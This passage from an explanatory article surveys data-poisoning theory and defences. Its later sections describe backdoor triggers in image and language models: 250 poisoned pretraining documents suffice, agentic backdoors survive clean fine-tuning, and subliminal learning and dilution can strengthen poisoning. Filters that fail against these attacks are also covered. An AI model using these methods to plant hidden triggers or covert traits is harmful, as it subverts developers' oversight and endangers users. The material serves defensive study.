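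Their learner also splits the data into parts, here of about 1/(7η) examples each, and takes a vote. With 10,000 examples and a noise rate of 0.1 percent, there are 70 parts of about 143 examples, and the adversary can reach at most ten of them. A good clean-data learner has an expected error of at most 7dη on a part of this size, or 2.8 percent for rectangles. The chance that a sixth or more of the models are wrong about a given test input is therefore at most six times that, or 16.8 percent. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong, the adversary can spoil at most another sixth, and the majority is still right. In general, the chance that the vote is wrong is at most 42dη.

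The size of the parts depends only on η, so a larger sample gives the learner more models without making any of them more accurate. The learner withstands the attack on the two circles because its error on clean data need not go to zero. In that example d is 3, and at a noise rate of 0.1 percent the bound is 12.6 percent, whereas a learner that kept improving on clean data would end up with an error near 100 percent.

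The factor d is unavoidable, as an example with a noise rate of 1 percent and 21 points that the class shatters shows. Twenty of the points have a probability of 0.5 percent each, and the last has 90 percent. In a sample of 10,000, each rare point appears about 50 times, and the adversary can change 100 examples. Once it knows which point the learner will face, it can make all the labels there positive or all negative, whichever does more harm. The labels at other points don't help the learner, because the class contains every combination of labels. The learner is therefore wrong at least half the time on the rare points, which have a total probability of 10 percent, so its error is at least about 5 percent.

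An untargeted adversary would have to spread the same 100 changes over the rare points. It could make four of them ambiguous by flipping half the labels at each. Those four points have a total probability of 2 percent, the usual limit of 2η.

Pruning can't help with the targeted attack, because some concept in the class fits the entire sample, including the false labels. The size of the unavoidable error remains uncertain. Hanneke and colleagues proved a lower bound of about dη/32, which is more than a thousand times smaller than their upper bound.

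### When no concept fits perfectly

In *agnostic* learning, even the best concept in the class may make mistakes on clean data, so we measure a learner by its *excess error*, which is its error minus that of the best concept.

Suppose all the trays on the gardener's heated bench give the same reading and each has a 50 percent chance of sprouting. No rule can predict them with an error below 50 percent, but an adversary can raise the error of a majority vote over 10,000 such trays to at least 95 percent. The number that sprout falls within 100 of 5,000 about 95 percent of the time, so changing about 1 percent of the labels is nearly always enough to tip the majority to the wrong side for the tray under test. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every *deterministic* learner, meaning one that makes no random choices, there is a distribution on which this kind of attack makes its error at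 least twice that of the best concept.

Randomised learners avoid this weakness. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025), Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues proved that the best possible excess error for such learners is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Their learner picks a concept at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of examples the concept contradicts. On the heated bench, the chance of predicting "sprouts" rises gradually with the share of trays that sprouted, whereas under a majority vote it would jump from 0 to 1.

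The square root comes from a compromise over how steep that rise should be. To keep its excess error on clean data near √η, the learner must predict "sprouts" nearly always when the true share is √η above one half, and almost never when it is √η below. At a noise rate of 1 percent, √η is 10 percent, so the chance of predicting "sprouts" has to climb from near 0 to near 100 percent as the share goes from 40 to 60 percent, an average of five points for each point in the share. The adversary can shift the share by one point in whichever direction makes a mistake more likely, so for some share in that range it can raise the chance of a mistake by about five points. A gentler slope would reduce the adversary's gain but increase the error on clean data.

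Each of the d benches holds about 1/d of the data. An adversary that concentrates all its corruptions on the bench under test corrupts a share dη of the records there, so dη replaces η under the square root.

Chornomaz and colleagues also proved that the learner does no worse if the adversary sees its random numbers in advance. The learner can draw one number r between 0 and 1 and predict "sprouts" whenever the chance of sprouting it calculates exceeds r. If the adversary can raise that chance from 50 to 55 percent, knowing r helps only when r lies between 0.50 and 0.55, which happens 5 percent of the time.

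The table compares the guarantees for learners with enough data and unlimited running time. The untargeted figures are for minimum disagreement, and the targeted ones omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Clean data | What the figure measures | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some concept fits perfectly | Error | 2η | dη |
| No concept need fit perfectly | Excess error | 2η | √(dη) |

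For rectangles at a noise rate of 1 percent, the targeted rates come to 4 and 20 percent.

### Predictions with a stated tolerance

These rates are still averages over test inputs, whereas someone who depends on one prediction would rather know how much corruption that prediction can withstand. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) proposed a guarantee for individual predictions in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*. For each input x, the learner returns a label y and a level η. The label must be correct whenever the target belongs to the concept class and the adversary has changed at most a fraction η of the sample, even if every change was aimed at x. The learner can also decline to give a guarantee.

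To find the level, the learner considers every concept that contradicts at most a fraction η of the training data. If the adversary changed no more than that fraction, the target is one of these concepts, because it contradicts only examples the adversary changed. In that case, if all these concepts give x the same label, that label must be right. Balcan and colleagues call the set of inputs on which the concepts all agree the *region of agreement*. The region shrinks as η grows, and the learner reports the largest η for which x is still inside.

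For the gardener, suppose some rectangle fits all 1,000 records and contains the reading x. A rectangle that leaves out x must lie to the left of x, to its right, above it or below it. If the best-fitting of these contradicts 45 records, then "positive" is correct as long as the adversary changed no more than 44. The level is high for readings near the middle of the rectangle and low near its edges.

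In general, the learner finds the fewest possible disagreements with x labelled positive, and again with x labelled negative. It returns the label with the lower count, and its level is one less than the higher count. Any program for minimum disagreement can find these counts if the learner adds enough copies of x with the required label to the sample. The learner is therefore fast only for classes where minimum disagreement is fast.

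No learner can give this guarantee for more inputs. Suppose some concept differs from the target on x and on at most a share 2η of the clean sample. As in the proof of the 2η limit, relabelling half of the examples on which they differ makes the two concepts indistinguishable, so a confident answer at x would be wrong for one of them. So a learner can offer level η under every attack only at inputs where all concepts this close to the target agree.

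The share of inputs with a guarantee depends on the class and the distribution. For halfspaces and points spread evenly over a ball in n dimensions, Balcan and colleagues show that the share without a guarantee is at most π√n(2η + α), where α is a sampling error. In nine dimensions, with 1 percent of the training data poisoned and α at 0.1 percent, the learner is confident about more than 80 percent of inputs. In 100 dimensions, the bound guarantees this for only about a third. The adversary can't cause a confident mistake within its budget, but it may be able to make the learner decline to answer.

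Balcan and colleagues also give a polynomial-time version for halfspaces with log-concave data and malicious noise. This version does prune the training data, because it uses the algorithm of Awasthi, Balcan and Long to find an accurate halfspace. It then gives guarantees only for points far enough from that halfspace's boundary.

### Partition and vote

Balcan and colleagues' guarantee requires a concept class that contains the target, and nobody can write down a useful one for photographs. Levine and Feizi's method, which doesn't require such a class, splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and returns the label with the most votes.

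A fixed formula assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example never moves another to a different part. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. Training must also be repeatable, so they sort the examples and fix the random seed for each part. Adding or deleting one example then changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

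Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380. Inserting or deleting one training example changes at most one model's vote, which reduces the lead of 240 by at most two. After 119 insertions or deletions, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, and one more could produce a tie. Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion, and may affect two parts, so the majority prediction stays the same after up to 59 replacements. The defender doesn't have to find the false examples or know anything about the attack.

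The drawback is that each model trains on very little data. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 and for the full MNIST dataset, which has 60,000 training images of all ten digits. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions after which half the test images still get a correct label.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes survived |
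|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

The method works well for digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen images. On CIFAR-10, it protects half the test images against only nine changes to the 50,000-image training set. Its accuracy is 70 percent, compared with about 95 percent for an ordinary network trained on the whole dataset in the SAGE experiments.

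Much better results are possible if the adversary can only flip labels. All the models can then share features learned from the whole set of images without labels, and each model uses only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version was 89.0 percent accurate on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images stayed correct against 392 flips.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the method by using each example to train several models, which gives stronger guarantees. Much larger improvements may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if an accurate prediction needs at least n clean examples, then a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n false ones. Partition and vote comes within a constant factor of that limit if its models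 learn from as few examples as possible, so if the conjecture is right, the way to tolerate more poison is to find learners that need less data.

### A vote that cannot change can still be wrong

The certificate for the 620 to 380 vote means no set of 119 insertions and deletions could have changed the winning label. If the data already contain that much poison, the clean data would have led to the same label. That label may still be wrong, because 620 models trained on clean data can make the same mistake.

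Balcan and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and correctness with a learner that always answers "negative". No amount of poisoned data can change its predictions, so it would be certified as perfectly stable, yet it is wrong about every positive input. Their own guarantee covers correctness, but it assumes the target is in the concept class. In the agnostic version, a confident prediction can be wrong, but only on inputs where every concept with low error is also wrong.

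Hanneke and colleagues show that, averaged over many inputs, the error under targeted attack is at most the learner's error on clean data plus the share of inputs whose prediction the adversary can change. If a learner has 5 percent error on clean data and the adversary can change 10 percent of its predictions, the error under attack is at most 15 percent. Levine and Feizi's last column also combines stability and correctness, since it counts only test images whose true label the researchers know. For a new image, the user has only the certificate of stability.

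### Certifying ordinary training

Most developers train one model on all their data and would prefer a guarantee for that model. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies how much poisoning it takes to change a linear classifier's prediction for one test input, and gives a partition-based method for computing a lower bound on that amount. The answer measures confidence in the training data and could also help someone contest a decision. For example, an applicant refused a loan has a stronger case if altering a few records could have reversed the result.

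*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks the effect of poisoned data on models trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps. At each step, the method computes a range for every parameter, containing every value that permitted changes to the data could produce. If all combinations of parameter values within the final ranges give an input the same label, no permitted attack can change that label. The method doesn't alter how the model learns. However, the ranges also include combinations that no permitted attack could produce, and this excess can accumulate over training until the ranges are too wide to give a useful guarantee.

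*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026), by Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, shows how to compute the guarantee exactly. It expresses the adversary's choices, every training step and the final test as one large optimisation problem, with yes-or-no variables for decisions such as whether to alter a given example. An exact solution gives the worst possible attack, and therefore the strongest guarantee that holds. If the solver runs out of time, its best bound so far is still valid.

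The exact method has so far worked only on very small problems. All the experiments used linear models, 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten input features. On an artificial dataset of 100 training points in two interlocking crescents, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only for five or fewer flipped labels. The faster range-based methods could certify nothing on these datasets, because a single example has so much influence when there are so few.

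These experiments measured overall damage, though the same formulation can handle an attack on a chosen input. Both methods assume that the initial parameters and the order of the training examples are fixed, so a certificate covers a single training run. A developer who retrains the model with a different random seed has to redo the calculation.

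## From 2022: hidden triggers and the filtering of language-model data

Suppose the gardener's records also include each tray's barcode, and somebody adds 20 false records in which the barcode ends in 0000 and the seeds sprout. A flexible learner will pick up this rule along with the true one. No genuine tray has such a barcode, so the extra rule doesn't affect predictions for genuine trays. But whoever added the records can later put a barcode ending in 0000 on any tray and get the prediction "sprouts".

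The extra rule is a *backdoor*, and the barcode is its *trigger*. Noise causes errors on inputs drawn from D, so a large enough clean test set will reveal them. Inputs drawn from D almost never contain the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can have as low a test error as one without. Attacks aimed at a single prediction also exploit the fact that rare inputs barely affect average error, but they change only the training data. A backdoor attacker also changes the test input, and can use the same trigger on any number of inputs.

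### A filter that uses the network's own features

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed an early filter for backdoors. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the 5,000 in one CIFAR-10 class. Each showed something from another class, such as a plane labelled as a bird, and carried a small mark, in one case a single grey pixel. The trained networks still classified 92 to 93 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but usually put images with the mark in the attacker's chosen class.

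The filter applies variance-based outlier removal to the network's internal features:

1. Train a network on all the data, false images included.
2. For each class, record the numbers that a late layer of the network computes for each image.
3. Find the direction in which these numbers vary most, and score each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction.
4. Delete the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of false images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

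The same calculation fails on raw pixels because genuine images differ from each other in far more than one pixel. During training, the network amplifies the mark because it strongly predicts the label, and this makes the false images easier to detect. In one of the harder cases, the filter missed 57 of 250 false images, but the share of marked images that the network classified as birds still fell from 74 to 2 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a network trained on clean data.

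Tran and colleagues prove that the filter works if the average of the false images is at least √(6/ε) · σ from the average of the clean ones, where ε is the share of the class that is false and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. That distance is about 11σ when 5 percent of the class is false and 77σ when 0.1 percent is, so the rarer the false images are, the further their average must be from the clean average for the guarantee to apply.

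An attacker can also make the false images harder to spot. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on false images whose internal features were close to those of genuine ones. The filter was given the class to search and could flag 135 images, more than the 100 that were false. It found none of the false images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

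Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the difficulty is more fundamental than a flaw in any one filter. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The results were plausible pictures of cats in hats. A network trained on them tended to classify other things wearing hats as cats.

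Some backdoors occur without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" more likely. A filter that deletes every example with a strong, rare feature would also delete training images with natural features like these. Whether the hats are an attack depends on who put them there and why, and the images don't contain that information. The same problem arises under malicious noise in Kearns and Li's construction, where two different targets produce identical data.

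Every filter therefore has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. The spectral filter assumes that false examples form a separate group in the network's features. Other filters assume that the trigger is small, or that training on false examples makes the model worse on clean examples. Levine and Feizi's partition-and-vote method assumes that a model needs only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can corrupt. Khaddaj and colleagues note that real datasets often violate this assumption because many useful features are rare.

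They instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when one more such example is added to the training set. An effective backdoor must have high strength at some point as false examples are added, since the trigger has no effect without them and a large effect once they are all included. If some natural feature is stronger, an attacker could use that one instead.

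To estimate feature strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks on random parts of CIFAR-10 for each attack. They then deleted the examples that appeared to share the strongest feature, usually 10 percent of the dataset. The table shows the accuracy on images with the trigger for four of their eight attacks. It includes an earlier filter by Jin and others, which relies on the premise that training on false examples doesn't help a network learn the clean ones. Accuracy on clean images was about 87 percent without a filter.

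| False examples | No filter | Spectral filter | Jin and others | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 1.5%, correct labels | 75.6% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |

Jin's filter did slightly better in all four, but much worse in one of the others, where it reached 71 percent against 85 for the new method. The second row also showed a gap in the new assumption. There were so many false examples that a random half of the data already contained enough to install the backdoor, and adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero until Khaddaj and colleagues used smaller random subsets.

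### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A malicious company that trains a model for a customer can do more than someone who can only plant training data. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a company can install backdoors that no efficient test can detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that the customer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it.

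Suppose the gardener buys a model that predicts a seedling's height in millimetres, and the true height is twice the temperature plus 1. The model is right almost everywhere but has a backdoor at exactly 7.31 degrees, where it predicts 90. To predict the height at 7.31 degrees, the gardener instead queries the model at two random temperatures, say 3 and 5 degrees, and gets 7 and 11. The line through these two points gives the correct height at 7.31 degrees, 15.62. Repeating this with other pairs and taking the median protects against an occasional wrong prediction.

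When the input includes measurements besides temperature, the method picks two random points on a line through the input so that each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary draw from D. The attacker can't corrupt many such points without ruining the model's average accuracy. The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of measurements n, but small errors in the answers can grow by a factor of order n.

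The guarantee has three conditions:

- The supplied model must be accurate on average, which the customer can check with a few fresh labelled examples.
- The customer must know the distribution of the inputs.
- The true labels must be close to a function with a suitable structure. It can be linear, a polynomial, or a function of yes-or-no variables that depends mostly on a few simple patterns, such as a shallow decision tree.

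The last condition is the obstacle for language models, because nobody knows of a comparable structure for the correct answers to open-ended questions. The method repairs a finished model, so it also doesn't help a developer decide which training data to delete.

A backdoor trigger can be a general rule, such as a writing style, that lets the attacker produce new triggers faster than a defender can block them. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who can only plant data can't make such a rule as hard to recover as a secret key if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. Training on those examples is already a way of learning the rule, so a defender with an equally large labelled sample could repeat the training and see which inputs set off the backdoor. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a rule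 that is too hard to learn, because training wouldn't install it.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. A secret rule that was easy to learn could be installed and recovered, while a similar rule built on a hard cryptographic problem could be neither. However, the defender needs examples correctly marked as having the trigger or not, and a developer who could mark the training data that way would delete the false examples.

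### Two hundred and fifty documents

Language models get most of their training from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict text collected largely from the web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker needs to know how many pages an attack takes. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, investigated this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models were trained on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.

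They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made up of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, a behaviour that is harmless but easy to measure. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

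The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion, the implied noise rate is

η = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016 percent. For the smallest model it is 0.0035 percent. At the lower rate, the gardener would collect about 619,000 records for each false one.

A defence that assumes a fixed share of false data is poorly suited to this threat. When η is 0.00016 percent, a model with a working backdoor can satisfy even the very strict guarantee that the average error stays below 2η. Doubling the amount of clean text halves η but leaves the attack about as strong as before. It also makes the false documents harder to detect by their effect on the variance. For the spectral filter's guarantee to apply to the whole corpus, those documents would have to be about 1,900σ from the clean average.

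A defence could instead be based on the number of false documents, as partition and vote is. But 250 insertions can change 250 votes, so protecting even a unanimous vote takes at least 501 models. Each would train on about 520 million of the 260 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, about a five-hundredth of the size of the single model the developer could have trained on all the data.

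In theory, a fixed number of false examples is the easy case, because the learner can train on a small random part of a large sample, as Gao and colleagues showed. Language-model developers can't use that remedy because their models need the large amount of text they collect.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller set of chosen examples. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In a separate experiment, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

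Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test that, on models with up to 4 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. Tests on clean inputs did not reveal it, since the poisoned models were as capable as clean ones and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

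Both experiments put the poison directly into the training corpus, so neither shows how much of it a developer's normal cleaning would have removed. A filter for garbled text might catch documents that are partly random tokens, but it is much less likely to catch the most effective poison that Hu and colleagues used, which looked like ordinary prose.

### Filters for web-scale and fine-tuning data

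Developers already discard most of the raw data they collect. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) gives two examples from image datasets. The LAION collection began with 20 to 30 billion candidate pairs of images and captions from the web. Removing duplicates and broken files left 12 to 15 billion, and a neural network then kept the 5.85 billion whose caption matched the image well enough. For the DINOv2 model, developers kept 142 million of 1.2 billion images, choosing those that resembled images in trusted collections.

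These steps select for quality and resemblance, so they remove careless errors better than deliberate ones. A picture of a cat in a hat with the caption "cat" would meet both criteria. Gupta and Passerone add a detector trained on images altered by three known attacks. Like SAGE, which uses two verified false images, the detector depends on having samples of the attack.

For fine-tuning data, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that needs no verified examples. The filter calculates how each training example would change the model's output layer, and splits that change into separate directions. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so a few directions dominate. A poisoned example also trains the model to link the trigger to the attacker's response, which spreads the change more evenly across directions. The filter scores each example by this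 evenness, looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores, and deletes the examples that score above the dip between them.

The filter was tested on a 7-billion-parameter model with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, with 10 percent of the data poisoned. Without the filter, the attacks succeeded between 50 and 99.5 percent of the time. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the success rate fell to zero. Accuracy on clean questions was about the same with or without the filter.

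On one dataset, WebQA, the filter also deleted many clean examples. The published scores imply that it removed about eight clean examples for every ten poisoned ones, or roughly 9 percent of the clean data. A rival filter deleted almost no clean examples from WebQA and missed about a tenth of the poisoned ones, yet the attacks still failed. In every attack, the poisoned answers ended with the same kind of invitation to click on a link, which may have made them easier to recognise than more varied answers.

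Pretraining would be a much harder test. If ordinary documents are as long as the poisoned ones in the 2025 experiment, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. A filter with a 9 percent false-alarm rate would delete 14 million of them to catch 250 poisoned ones. A developer used to discarding most of the web might accept that loss. But 250 documents would not form a visible second peak, so the filter would have to use a preset cutoff, and Zhao and colleagues report tests only on data that was 1 to 90 percent poison.

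Another approach adds examples instead of deleting them. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the defender plants its own triggers in 1 percent of the fine-tuning data. This reduced the success of several attacks to nearly zero, but smaller proportions failed against the stronger triggers.

### Harm with no visible false example

All these filters check individual examples for problems. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. An earlier and stranger case is *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in July 2025.

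*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it does an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers. They then train a "student" model only on the numbers. The student sometimes picks up the obsession anyway, and may answer a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Researchers have seen this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in some small open models.

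The effect requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so an attacker would need to know or guess which model the victim will fine-tune. Mixing in data from a teacher without the trait can also nearly eliminate the effect, and in one study a quarter of the data was enough. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. A later experiment also produced it by fine-tuning all the parameters, although in most of those runs it disappeared as training continued.

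When the conditions hold, the lists of numbers contain nothing for a content filter to detect. Each list is a valid answer to its question, and a human reader could not tell which ones came from the teacher model with a preference for cats.

### When clean data completes the attack

*Homeopathic Learning: Diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports the later experiment. A teacher model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then mixed the lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the same teacher model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English.

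Longer training was not the cause. A student trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for the same number of steps never used German, and training on 20 times as many poisoned lists led to German at most 4 percent of the time.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows the same effect without a teacher. The researchers poisoned the training data with 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. They then tested whether the patch would also make the model classify a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as a 7. It did so for 9.8 percent of test images, and for 60.5 percent after they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2 percent.

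Clarke and colleagues argue that poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. Every list with the German trait has both the number task and the name Michael, so the student can link the trait to either, and it tends to learn the link to the task. Ordinary conversations have no number task, so the trait doesn't appear in them. The clean lists have the task without the trait, so only the name can account for it. Correctly labelled additions can't hurt the closure algorithm, but here they help the attack by separating the name from the task.

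The effect occurs only when the poisoned examples share a feature that the clean ones lack, and the clean examples otherwise resemble the poisoned ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions reduced German answers to zero. The experiments used the digit classifier and two small language models. Dilution doesn't always have this effect, since it made little difference to the attacks that Souly and colleagues studied.

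Clarke and colleagues did not test a filter, but a simple regression model they propose suggests what partial pruning would do. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the student displays is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

The parameter q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The parameters a and c reflect how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The table uses their illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with q = 1.

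| Data | Poisoned | Clean | Share of the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison alone | 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| Poison and clean data | 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| Half the poison deleted | 2,500 | 100,000 | 62% |
| 90% deleted | 500 | 100,000 | 25% |
| 99% deleted | 50 | 100,000 | 3% |

A filter that removes half the poisoned data therefore gives much less than half the protection, and it must remove 99 percent to reverse the effect of the clean data. The experiments also suggest that a minimum number of poisoned examples is needed, since one model began to learn the trait from about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

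In this model, deleting lists never makes things worse, but replacing them with clean ones can. In sets of 30,000 lists, the student never answered in German when all the lists were poisoned, but did so 59 percent of the time when 30 percent were. A developer who started with the fully poisoned set, deleted 70 percent of the lists and replaced them with clean ones would have created a backdoor.

Testing suspect data separately is also risky. A developer might train a small model on a doubtful batch, find nothing wrong, and add the batch to a larger collection that contains the contrast needed for the poisoning to work. It may be safer to edit the data so that poisoned and clean examples no longer differ in any visible way. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings, including some where it had been above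 90 percent. However, they knew the name was the trigger, and a real defender would have to guess that.
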